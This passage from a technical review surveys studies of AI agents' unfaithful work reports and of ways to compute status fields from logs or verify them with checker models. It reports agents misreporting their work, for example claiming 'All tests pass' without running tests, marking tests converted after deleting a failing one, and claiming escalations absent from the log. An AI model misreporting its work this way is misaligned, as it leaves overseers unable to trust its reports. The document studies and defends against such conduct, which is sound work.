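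It also does not show that the reports are false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure this by having a model decide whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not classify. They then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. The model found support for 67% of the claims and the human coder for 36%, and the kappa for their agreement was 0.185. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rightly drew no conclusions from the rate of unsupported claims.

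A few of the hand-checked examples are still informative. One report included the claim "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. Another described a new pull request, although the log contained no command to create one.

The study also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than the actions it had taken. The step behind this measure did pass its hand check, but it reduces all work to six broad types of action. The study did not test coordinators, but if the same holds for them, a final report might describe the work the subagents were assigned even when they did something else.

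### Carelessness or deception

Neither OverclaimBench nor Guo and colleagues tried to establish whether models intended to deceive. Guo and colleagues use the word "deception" for any report that implies success when the run failed. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes many self-serving falsehoods from 16 models that ran for dozens to hundreds of hours, but no case in which a model stated in its reasoning that it would lie and then lied.

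There is better evidence that models sometimes had the correct information when they wrote a misleading report. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then marked the integration tests as converted, with a tick, in its report. In Guo and colleagues' logs, lines such as "Extracted value: None" come before a confident answer. These agents may still have misjudged the importance of the information. The agent that removed the test also reasoned that most of the core functionality was intact.

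One way to separate carelessness from deception is to have the agent write the same report again with better information. *The Agent Knew* (2026) did this from an identical starting point, adding either a reminder to re-check the report, a log of the agent's actions or an instruction to disclose any gaps. If the agent had lost track of its work, it should write an accurate report when given the log, so a report that stayed false would need another explanation. The plain reminder increased false reports. This is evidence against simple forgetfulness, although the reminder might also just prompt a model to write that it had checked.

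The direction of the errors would also help identify carelessness. A careless agent should sometimes report less work than it did, but OverclaimBench cannot detect such underreporting because it labels a run complete whenever the agents touched every file, regardless of what the report contains.

A model's actions alone are a poor guide to whether its report is deceptive. In the pilot for *Truthgate* (2026), a small model was given 36 coding tasks with contradictory tests. A label based only on the model's actions marked nine runs as falsely "done", but in all nine the model had edited the contradictory test and disclosed the edit. The model did not hide a failure in any of its 36 reports.

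Training could also produce misleading reports without carelessness or a plan to deceive. OverclaimBench suggests, but does not test, that if graders reward reports that look complete, models may learn to write them whether or not the work is complete. It notes that OpenAI responded to false claims by its o3 model by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. When subagents do the work, the coordinator may also never have received the information that its report contradicts.

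## Computing the status from the record instead of asking for it

Software that holds every agent's log can report which files a subagent skipped, even if the coordinator never received the list. A developer can also use ordinary code to compute many other status fields from what the agents wrote, such as whether they agreed. The model still supplies the answers, the reasons and the prose, but code fills in the labels. This keeps the model from making the status claim at all, whereas the location checks on AITRAP's announced fixes compared claims with a record only after the coordinator had broadcast them.

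This works only for fields that the record can settle, not for judgements such as "well supported".

### Three rules for the reconciler

The reconciler in the first section switched from model Y's "approve" to model X's "reject" but reported "consensus: true" and "changed: false". Three short rules, based on the definitions in that section, replace both fields and add a third field that names the reviewer whose answer prevailed.

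```
x, y         = clean(X's answer), clean(Y's answer)
first, final = clean(reconciler's first answer), clean(its final answer)

if any of the four is missing or unrecognised:
    send the case to a person and stop

consensus  = (x == y)
changed    = (first != final)
sided_with = the reviewers whose answer == final
```

The function "clean" removes capitals and stray spaces, and accepts only "approve" or "reject".

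| Field | Comparison | Computed | Reported by the reconciler |
|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | "reject" with "approve" | false | true |
| changed | "approve" with "reject" | true | false |
| sided_with | "reject" with each reviewer's answer | X | not reported |

The code contradicts both reported fields. Running the third rule on the reconciler's first answer gives Y, so the pipeline can also record that the reconciler switched from agreeing with Y to agreeing with X.

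To compute "changed", the code needs a first answer that the pipeline saved before the reconciler read the other two answers. If the reconciler fills in an "initial answer" field at the end, the code compares two self-reports and may miss a change.

A developer can overwrite the model's fields with the computed ones, or keep both and count how often they differ. No published study has yet made that count. Neither option corrects the reconciler's prose, so an accurate field can still appear next to a false sentence such as "both reviewers favoured rejection".

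### An anchor, its checks and five outcomes

*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) turns this idea into a full procedure for pipelines in which software acts on a model's answer without a person reading it. The anchor is the main model's answer at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. The checks are one or two further answers to the same question. A check can come from the same model with an altered prompt, such as one with the multiple-choice options in reverse order, or from a model of similar size from a different family with the original prompt.

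Every answer comes with a stated confidence from 0 to 100. Code extracts the field that later software will act on, compares each check with the anchor, and assigns one of five outcomes. An answer is valid if the code can extract a value of the right type from it.

| Outcome | When the code assigns it | Recorded answer | Recorded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGREE | All answers are valid and every check matches the anchor | the anchor's | the anchor's |
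| DISAGREE | The anchor is valid and at least one valid check differs from it | the anchor's | the lowest of all valid answers |
| SINGLE_FALLBACK | The anchor is valid, at least one check is invalid, and no valid check differs | the anchor's | the anchor's |
| SINGLE_FALLBACK* | The anchor is invalid but at least one check is valid | the first valid check's | that check's |
| INVALID | No answer is valid | none | none |

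The pipeline acts automatically only on AGREE and sends everything else to a person.

If the anchor is valid, a check can lower the recorded confidence but never raise it. Suppose the anchor's confidence is 80. If a check agrees with a confidence of 95, the recorded confidence is still 80, because AGREE always takes the anchor's figure. If a check disagrees with a confidence of 60, the recorded confidence is 60. Every outcome with a valid anchor uses either the anchor's figure or a minimum that includes it, so the result cannot exceed 80. Chejarla calls this a property of the algebra and does not claim that the result is well calibrated.

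Under the same rule, however, even a highly confident disagreement can leave the confidence unchanged. If a check disagrees and reports a confidence of 95, the minimum is still 80. It also stays at 80 if neither check produces a readable answer. A pipeline that passes on the confidence without the outcome would therefore hide some disagreements and some unchecked cases.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a stricter design for agents that write conflicting values to a shared memory. Its code stores each agent's stated confidence for later audits but never uses it to settle a conflict. If the competing values' scores are too close, the code keeps both values.

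### What the checks caught

Chejarla tested the procedure on 6,000 questions from six datasets of arithmetic, multiple-choice and short factual questions. Each of eight open-weight models served as the anchor for every question, giving 48,000 cases. With two checks, one of each kind, the published rates convert to the following counts per 1,000 cases.

| | Anchor correct | Anchor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
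| AGREE, acted on automatically | 663 | 38 | 701 |
| Any other outcome, sent to a person | 101 | 198 | 299 |
| Total | 764 | 236 | 1,000 |

The error rate is 5.4% among automated cases and 23.6% overall. The procedure still acts on 38 of the 236 errors (16%), and about a third of the cases it sends to a person are correct.

The results behind those averages differ widely between datasets. For the version with a single check by another model, one can calculate how often an agreed answer is wrong from the published rates.

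| Dataset | Anchor correct | Both models agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 95% | 94% | 2% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 81% | 81% | 11% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 69% | 64% | 11% |
| NQ-Open (web search questions) | 26% | 32% | 44% |

On NQ-Open, the second model repeated a wrong anchor only 19% of the time, the lowest rate in the study. But nearly three quarters of the anchors were wrong, so there were still almost as many wrong agreements as right ones. As with the consensus flag in the first section, a developer can't apply a rate measured on easy questions to hard ones.

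The pipeline's error rate depended on which model supplied the check. When the check was a second, more random sample from the anchor's own model, the pipeline automated 84.0% of cases, and 13.6% of those were wrong. When the check came from a model in another family, the pipeline automated 76.2% of cases, and 7.7% of those were wrong. On MMLU, when the anchor was wrong, the same-model sample repeated its answer 72% of the time, and the other model did so 44% of the time.

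The fixed rule itself contributes little to catching errors. Chejarla compared it with semantic entropy, a method that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. When that method used three samples split between the same two models and acted only if all three matched, it also automated 70.1% of cases, with 5.6% wrong. The fixed rule's advantage is that it produces a named outcome that anyone can recompute from the stored answers.

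Always keeping the anchor's answer is slightly less accurate than taking a majority vote over the same three answers, which would have been right in 77.9% of cases instead of 76.4%. In 3.3% of cases the two checks agreed on an answer that differed from the anchor's, and the anchor was wrong in 79% of those. The procedure marks these cases DISAGREE but still records the anchor's answer. Chejarla accepts the lower accuracy so that the answer does not change with the choice of checks.

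Even when the outcome can be recomputed from the record, repeating the calls may also not reproduce the answers. When Chejarla repeated the calls for 9,600 cases, the anchor changed in 7.7% of them even at a temperature of 0, and the decision on whether to act automatically changed in 5.2%.

### Juror disagreement as a subtraction

When judges give scores, code can compute how far apart they are. Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, describes open-source software that puts an agent through a hostile conversation and then has three jurors score the transcript from 0 to 10 on measures such as safety. The jurors are a rigorous, a lenient and a contrarian persona, all normally running on the same model. For each measure,

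spread = highest juror score − lowest juror score

confidence = 1 − spread / 10

and the reported score is the median. No juror has to state whether the panel agreed. If the jurors give 9, 8 and 3, the score is 8, the spread is 6 and the confidence is 0.4.

In two of the three voting modes, if the spread exceeds a set threshold, the jurors read one another's reasoning and score the measure again. The software then computes the confidence from the new scores. If the juror that gave 3 moves to 7, the spread falls to 2 and the confidence doubles to 0.8, although the transcript is the same. The juror may have noticed a mistake or may have conformed. Storing the first-round spread beside the final one would show readers that the jurors agreed only after rescoring.

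A separate dissent flag appears only when a juror's score is well below the median. Scores of 9, 9 and 3 can raise it, but 3, 3 and 9 can't, even though the spread is the same. This makes sense for a safety test, where missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, but a developer who reused the flag as a general "unanimous" field would miss half of the splits.

A narrow spread also does not show that the scores are right. For customer-support agents running on GPT-5.5, the median overall score was 6.6 when the jurors ran on a large model and 9.0 when they ran on a small local one. The spread compares jurors within one panel, so it does not measure differences between panels.

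The software can also compare an agent's statements with its tool calls. In one test, a medical triage agent reported "Escalation placed and clinical note added", but the log had no matching call for either action. A pipeline could avoid the false escalation claim by setting an "escalated" field to true only when the log contains a successful call to the escalation tool. The agent still received an overall score of 7.4 out of 10, so the score is much less informative here than the log.

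### Missing evidence that never becomes a pass

Code that computes a PASS has to handle checks that did not run. A rule such as "pass if no check failed" approves work that nobody checked. "Pass if every check succeeded" has the same flaw when the list of checks is empty, because in Python and many other languages, testing whether every item in an empty list meets a condition returns true. A consensus rule can fail in the same way if all the agents crash and leave no answers to compare.

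*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reviewing an agent's finished work, with rules designed to prevent this. Six model roles split the work into claims, list the requirements, propose and run tests, and review the results. None of them can award a pass. Ordinary code combines the results into a verdict, using the first row below that applies.

| Results of the required checks | Verdict |
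|---|---|
| At least one mandatory requirement is conclusively refuted | REFUTED |
| There is at least one check, and all of them hold | VERIFIED |
| Every check either holds or was impossible to run | PARTIAL |
| Anything else, such as a crashed or malformed check | UNVERIFIED |

Two further rules can lower a final result of VERIFIED. It becomes UNVERIFIED if all the evidence comes from the agent's own recorded tool calls and none from inspecting the files it delivered, and SUPPORTED if some of the evidence is only limited. Read literally, the published formula gives PARTIAL even when none of the checks could be run. PARTIAL ranks above UNVERIFIED, so it is a generous label for a result with no evidence, but it is still not a pass.

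Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts per task. Of the 36 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, the system ranked a passing attempt first on 30. A scoring method that used the same model did so on 24. The comparison favours the new system in two ways. The best published result for the scoring method, with a different model, is about 28. Sun and colleagues also count a task as solved if any of the attempts tied for first place passed, although a real pipeline would have to pick one. Ties are more likely with five possible verdicts than with a fine-grained score.

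The six misses came from problems that fixed rules cannot repair. In two tasks, the system verified a failing attempt because the models had based their checks on files the agent had changed. In two more, it refuted the only passing attempt after reading one requirement too literally. In the last two, the decisive check needed software that the test environment could not run.

The system's refutations also helped an agent while it worked. With them, it solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, and 11 of 12 research-level mathematics problems, up from 8. Each task ran only once per condition, and the checking made runs roughly ten times longer.

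### Settling the conclusions before a model writes

Aghaebe and colleagues separate deciding what a group thinks from writing it down, which a summarizer usually does in a single step. They worked with film reviews, and for about 40% of the films, critics directly contradicted each other on some aspect. A model first reduces each review to opinions on seven aspects, such as plot, script and pacing. Code then looks for the set of opinions with the smallest total distance from the individual reviews. Finally, a model turns each opinion in that set into a sentence and the sentences into a paragraph.

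Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on how clearly they showed disagreement among the critics. In the baseline, the writing model is prompted to combine the reviews itself.

| Writing model | Model combines the reviews | Code combines them first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

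The rule greatly improved the scores of the two LLaMA models, made little difference to Qwen's and lowered GPT-5's. Aghaebe and colleagues describe the results as consistently strong across models, which fits the smaller models much better than GPT-5. They also read the summaries of 50 films themselves and found the same pattern, but they chose films on which the automatic scores already diverged.

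A fixed rule can also hide disagreement. Suppose seven critics praise a script, three dislike it, and the code picks the conclusion with the smallest total distance from the reviews. "Good" differs from three reviews and "bad" from seven, so the code picks "good", as a majority vote would. The final text can reflect the three objections only if the pipeline passes the counts to the writing model. The rule also doesn't correct mistakes from the first step, so if the extracting model misreads a sarcastic review as praise, the code counts it as praise.

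### Quotations found in no source

Judges often support a verdict with a quotation, and code can check whether the quoted words appear in the record. This check needs only a text search, whereas the gate on debate summaries needed a second model to decide whether the record supported a sentence.

*EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a standard format for evaluation records and includes software that runs such a search. The paper applies the format to evaluations of three agents in credit underwriting, exam grading and healthcare operations. A jury of models decided many of the questions, such as whether an agent had abandoned a policy, and cited evidence for its decisions. The software rejected 77 jury decisions for invalid evidence. In 70 of them, the only evidence was a juror's quotation that did not appear in any source for that turn of the conversation. The other seven cited only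 the user's message, which can show what the user asked the agent to do but not what the agent did.

In the credit evaluation, the software rejected 49 of the jury's 184 decisions (27%), 43 of them over quotations. It records these rejections as evaluator faults and excludes them from the agent's scores.

Some of the 70 quotations may not be inventions. The search ignores capitalization, but a quotation could still fail if the juror tidied up its grammar or took it from a neighbouring turn. Three evaluations are a small sample, and Bousetouane is affiliated with the company that maintains both the format and the software behind the evaluations. A quotation that passes may still be irrelevant to the verdict, since the search shows only that someone wrote those words.

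### Answers that code cannot compare as they stand

All these rules depend on recognising when two answers are the same. Chejarla compares each type of answer differently. The code strips currency symbols and thousands separators from numbers, and ignores capitals, punctuation and articles in short text. Even so, "Yale" and "Yale University" count as different answers.

Looser rules cause the opposite error, matching answers that differ. A search for the word "approve" also matches "do not approve". In Chejarla's rule for dates, a missing month or day matches anything, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000. If the anchor is "2000" and the two checks give those two dates, the outcome is AGREE, although the checks contradict each other. Chejarla specified this rule but did not test it on real questions. Code that sets a "consensus" field should compare every pair of answers,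 because two answers can match the same central answer without matching each other.

For free text, a model has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, as in Pitre and colleagues' debates, so the field is no longer purely computed. Chejarla tried a small entailment model for this on short factual answers. Of 200 pairs it merged, 16 (8%) were clearly wrong, including "kiwano" with "kiwi", which are different fruits. Using the model also made the procedure slightly worse at detecting errors.

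It is often easier to have each agent choose from a fixed list and put its reasons in a separate field, so that code can compare the choices exactly. But an agent's choice can contradict its reasons, as judges' verdicts sometimes do, and the code would count only the choice.

### Records with gaps

A computed field is accurate only if the record is complete. If the logging software drops the tool call that escalated a case, the field will show that the agent never escalated it, and that error will look more trustworthy than a model's guess. If the software misses a subagent's session, the code will list files the subagent read as unread.

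Recomputation can detect later edits to a record. When Bousetouane changed one evaluation's result by hand from BLOCK to PASS, three separate checks rejected it because PASS did not follow from the stored findings. As the specification states, the software cannot show that the stored material came from a real run.

The tests behind a computed PASS can also be too narrow. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to write a fast routine for a matrix calculation. The benchmark's code gave the routine full marks after testing its correctness on only one random matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues' system tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the routine broke the task's stated requirement.

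### Correctly computed agreement on wrong answers

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often agreement goes with a correct answer when code computes the agreement and there is no misreporting. In a graduate course, 53 participants collected 265,000 answers from three models in OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 family, in batches of 50 answers to the same question. Agreement is the share of answers in a batch that match the most common one. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

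On GPQA, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those (95% interval 40% to 56%). The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 36% of those. The larger model was no more accurate overall, so its extra agreement was misleading.

Agreement still rose with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark that Ding tested, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match in ranking). It also helped save money, because stopping once a clear majority had formed cut the number of samples by 60% without adding errors. Some of the apparent errors may come from ambiguous questions or faulty answer keys.

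Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to find out why wrong answers agree so strongly. They simulated independent votes by drawing from each question's usual mix of answers, estimated from other runs on that question. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among GPT-4.1's wrong answers. Most of this agreement therefore arises because the model tends to give the same wrong answer to a given question, so asking it more often usually repeats that answer.

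Different models sometimes favour the same wrong answer. In a small follow-up with 46 GPQA questions, Ding found 15 that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. The result was similar for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the same option on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 it was 6 of 12, which could be chance. All four models missed the same six questions, and on at least one of these they all chose the same option. Code comparing their answers to that question would correctly return "consensus: true", even though the answer is wrong.

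## Asking a second model to check the report

Ordinary code cannot check whether a summary is fair or whether the record supports a claim such as "the fix works". A reader has to judge that from the record, and in a pipeline with thousands of reports the reader is usually another model. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* measured how well a model can do this with reports from SWE-chat, the public collection of developers' sessions.

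### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

The researchers first collected cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 of these claims into four categories and put a few in more than one.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its work to the wrong repository |
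| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, although no test had isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent placed a fix in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

Agents make many of these claims after doing real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. Another agent tested a plugin with a mock client, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and told the user it would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. A checker that only looked for a successful test would pass both reports. The checker needs to compare what the test covered with what the agent claimed.

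To estimate how common such claims are, the researchers annotated 435 work reports from a separate random sample. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. "Unfaithful" includes claims that go further than the evidence, so some unfaithful claims may still be true.

### FaithDetector against a plain question

FaithDetector, the checker in the same study, runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the session record up to the report. Guided by the four categories, it picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record, and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with excerpts and reasons. The baseline gave the same model the same material and only the question, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

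The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims.

| | Unfaithful claims flagged | Faithful claims flagged by mistake | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 (87.0%) | 42 of 1,872 (2.2%) | 93.06% |
| Baseline | 289 of 484 (59.7%) | 78 of 1,872 (4.2%) | 80.42% |

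The difference in macro-F1 is 12.64 points (95% interval 9.71 to 15.49). It doesn't show that the four categories helped, because FaithDetector also goes through the claims one at a time, whereas the baseline could stop after finding a few.

In one report that only FaithDetector flagged, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The human annotators were satisfied because the record showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the installation succeeded. FaithDetector raised the alarm because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. Some of the 42 false alarms may therefore be disagreements about how much evidence a claim needs.

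The 87% covers only claims that the annotation process extracted from the reports, so it leaves out any false claims the process missed. The researchers also acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

### What a flag means when false claims are rarer

FaithDetector's flags were right in 421 of 463 cases, a positive predictive value of 91%. The base rate for comparison is the share of claims that were unfaithful, 484 of 2,356 (20.5%). The 37% figure is a share of reports, so it isn't the base rate for individual claims.

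If b is the share of claims that are unfaithful, c the share of those that the checker flags, and f the share of faithful claims that it flags by mistake, then

positive predictive value = cb / (cb + f(1 − b))

With c = 0.870 and f = 0.022, the value falls as a team's agents improve. The value for the consensus flag in the first section fell similarly when real agreement became rarer.

| Unfaithful claims | Flags per 1,000 claims | Flags that are correct |
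|---|---|---|
| 20.5%, as in the study | 197 | 91% |
| 5% | 65 | 67% |
| 1% | 31 | 28% |

At the study's base rate, about 3.3% of the claims that FaithDetector left unflagged were unfaithful.

A pipeline that rejects a whole report because of one flag will have a higher error rate than these figures. The reports averaged about six claims each. If false alarms are independent, a completely accurate report with six claims has about a 13% chance of getting at least one.

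At least 336 of the 484 unfaithful claims (69%) also come from no more than 57 reports, because reports with only one or two such claims account for at most 148. FaithDetector's measured recall therefore depends heavily on how it did on those reports.

### A trust score for every field

Sometimes only one field of a long structured output is wrong, and a reviewer needs to know which. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) presents CONSTRUCT, which scores each top-level field and the whole output from 0 to 1. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which develops CONSTRUCT.

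The checking model receives the original instructions, the source document, the schema and the finished output. CONSTRUCT calls it five times in parallel:

1. One call argues why the output might be wrong and then scores the whole output.
2. One call scores every field from 0 to 100.
3. One call rates every field on a five-step scale from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect".
4. Two calls list the fields that look wrong and then score the whole output.

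In the last two calls, a listed field gets 0.1 and every other field gets 0.9. A field's final score is the average of its four scores, so a field judged correct in all four calls gets (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.95.

For the whole output, CONSTRUCT first turns each of the two sets of direct field scores into one number with the harmonic mean:

n / (1/S₁ + 1/S₂ + … + 1/Sₙ)

The harmonic mean gives low scores more weight than an ordinary average does. Four fields with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.73 but a harmonic mean of 0.17. CONSTRUCT then averages the two harmonic means with the three scores for the whole output.

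That last average can still hide an error. In one example, a shopkeeper reported that a customer had slipped, and the extracting model invented an insured object with a made-up ID. CONSTRUCT scored that field 0.25 and the other three 0.95, but gave the whole output 0.64. A pipeline that checked only whether the overall score was above 0.5 would have let the invented object through.

Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on financial news, personal data, insurance claims and data tables. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced the outputs, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked them all. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a lower score than a randomly chosen correct one. CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for whole outputs on every dataset and for all five models. For single fields, it also outperformed a judge model that used a separate call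 for each field. Removing any one of CONSTRUCT's five calls lowered the AUROC by 3.2% to 5.7%, and adding more calls raised it by less than 1%.

The comparison somewhat favored CONSTRUCT. The competing judges' prompt covered helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy, while CONSTRUCT's prompts concentrated on errors. A judge with a stricter prompt might have performed closer to CONSTRUCT.

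AUROC also measures only the ranking, so a developer can't tell from it how many outputs to review. Goh and Mueller describe a workflow in which people handle the 1% to 5% of cases that the model can't be trusted with. On their own datasets, between 24% and 70% of GPT-5's outputs had at least one wrong field. Even with a perfect ranking, a team that reviewed 5% of those outputs would miss most of the errors.

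None of the datasets had fields like "consensus" or "changed". A developer could give CONSTRUCT the reviewers' answers as the source document and have it score a reconciler's status fields, but fixed rules can determine "consensus" and "changed" with less compute.

### Explanations that did not help

Access to a model's explanation of its answer may not help a checker. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that label a news article's attitude to a named person or organisation as negative, neutral or positive. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, reconsidered some of the labels. In an exploratory analysis, using Gemma's explanations and other structured output fields for further verification brought no reliable improvement.

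The study used one language model and one response per item, so it can't show that explanations never help. But the result fits the finding that judges' rationales tend to support their verdicts even when the verdicts are wrong. The pipeline also gets the extra fields only after calling Gemma, so it can't use them to avoid that call.

The same study shows why pipeline designers should be careful about letting a checker overwrite answers. Chatterjee and colleagues took the classifier's 216 least confident predictions on a set of Slovenian news articles. Of these, 90 were wrong and 126 were right.

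| What replaced the classifier's answer | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| A second classifier | 24 | 59 |
| The average of both classifiers | 20 | 42 |
| Gemma, with the entity's name hidden | 8 | 17 |
| Gemma, with the name shown | 11 | 9 |

Correcting all 90 errors without introducing new ones would have raised macro-F1 by 9.14 points. The best of these options raised it by 0.90, which could be due to chance. On English political news, the gains were small but clearer, at 1.51 points for averaging and 1.28 for Gemma. Low confidence was a good way to find errors in both datasets, but a developer would have to test separately whether the second model should correct them or only send them to a person.

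### Hiding the answer from the checker

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs for analysing long agent transcripts. One or more models label what the agent was doing at each stage. A verifier model can then review labels with low confidence or low agreement, plus a random sample. The verifier sees the original label, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that its review is not a blind independent assessment, even if it is a different model.

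They also warn against treating the share of labels the verifier changes as an error rate. The verifier may change few labels because the labels are good, because it deferred to them, or because it proposed changes with a confidence below 0.6, which the software does not apply.

Chatterjee and colleagues' data show how much the original answer can matter. They had Gemma label every article in four datasets, once without the classifier's output and once with it. The table gives the change in macro-F1 relative to the classifier alone.

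| Dataset | Gemma without the classifier's answer | Gemma with the classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian, Bosnian and Croatian news | −22.90 | −1.13 |
| Slovenian news, first set | −31.98 | −3.80 |
| Slovenian news, second set | −10.70 | +0.40 |
| English political news | −5.46 | +0.50 |

Gemma's answers were much better when it saw the classifier's, but it may have improved by copying them, so this isn't necessarily an argument against blind checking. A checker that copied every answer would score 0 in the last column and catch no errors. Gemma's results in that column are close to 0, as one would expect if it mostly deferred to the classifier, although it may also have made sensible use of the information.

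A second model that sees the answer it is checking can agree more often than one that doesn't, yet its agreement can be weaker evidence. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a checker that hasn't seen it agrees with 85% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. When this checker agrees, the odds become 4 × 0.85/0.15, or about 23 to 1, and the chance that the answer is right rises to 96%. Now suppose a checker that sees the answer agrees with 98% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Its agreement raises the odds only to 5.6 to 1, an 85% chance that the answer is right.

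A blind checker also has to be good at the task. If it is much weaker than the first model, as Gemma was on the first two datasets, many of its disagreements will come from its own mistakes.

To check a reconciler's "consensus" field, the second model can read the reviewers' answers without seeing the field and decide whether they agree. Code then compares the two labels. Qian tested debaters' agreement labels this way. A developer can also turn a factual claim into a question. The agent that reported 14 pending to-do items had started with six and added four. A checker asked whether 14 is right might accept it, but one asked to count the items would get 10.

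Some checks can't be completely blind. A checker has to read a summary to judge whether it is fair, and FaithDetector has to read the claims it tests. The pipeline can still hide the aggregator's label, the reasons for that label and other checkers' verdicts from the checker. Each of CONSTRUCT's five calls receives the finished output, including any status fields, but not the other calls' scores.

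### Checkers that read one another's findings

Checkers can lose their independence by sharing notes. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) had the agents from a failed run work out which component had caused the failure. Each agent wrote an assessment of its own behaviour and that of the others, then voted privately. In one version, each agent saw only its own assessment when voting, and in another it first read a summary of everyone's assessments.

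Reading the summary made unanimous votes more common in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. Votes were unanimous in 0–39% of cases without the summary and 30–79% with it.

| Benchmark | Unanimous before reading | Unanimous after reading | Change in accuracy for the three models, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm with 12 agents | 0–4% | 30–55% | −49.0, −49.0, −12.7 |
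| Rehabilitation clinic | 10–39% | 62–79% | −5.3, −2.0, +1.3 |
| Who&When, a set of varied tasks | 23–36% | 57–73% | +2.5, +1.7, −3.3 |

Only the changes on the trading benchmark are statistically significant, and two of them are very large. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 36.3%, and the share of unanimous votes rose from 0% to 55%.

The trading data included financial results dated later than the simulated day, a conspicuous but harmless oddity that many agents mentioned in their assessments. After reading the summary, they often kept their own suspect and added the agent that had handled those results. Suppose eight of 12 agents correctly blame the news analyst. If all 12 then add the fundamentals analyst, the wrong suspect wins by 12 votes to eight, even though the original eight still blame the news analyst.

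The size of the loss probably depends on that oddity, which the researchers chose to leave in. The summary also listed every component that more than one agent had flagged, which made those components stand out. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest testing a summary without this list.

Letting the agents question one another broke up much of the unanimity, but accuracy on the trading benchmark stayed 17 to 35 points below that of independent votes.

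Independent voting was more accurate than a single evaluator in all nine combinations, significantly so in eight. It used 5 to 23 times as many tokens on the two benchmarks with full usage records. The vote-counting method uses the true number of faulty components, which may give the group an advantage over the single evaluator. This doesn't affect the comparison between voting before and after reading, because both used the same method. A pipeline with several checkers should therefore collect and store every verdict before any checker reads another's.

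### Calibrating the checker's own PASS

A checker's "PASS" is another status field. A third model could check it, but that model's verdict would need checking too. Masłowski and Chudziak's test of a summarizer that validated its own work had this problem, because it relied on a model's judgement to determine which approvals were wrong. The same problem applies to the model that audited judges' critiques against their verdicts. At some point, a developer needs cases with answers that don't come from a model.

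One way to test the checker is to have people label a random sample of reports without seeing its verdicts. The sample has to include reports the checker passed as well as ones it flagged, because reviewing only flagged reports doesn't show what the checker missed. If people find no errors in n randomly chosen passed reports, the true error rate among passed reports is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That limit is about 5% for 60 reports and 1% for 300.

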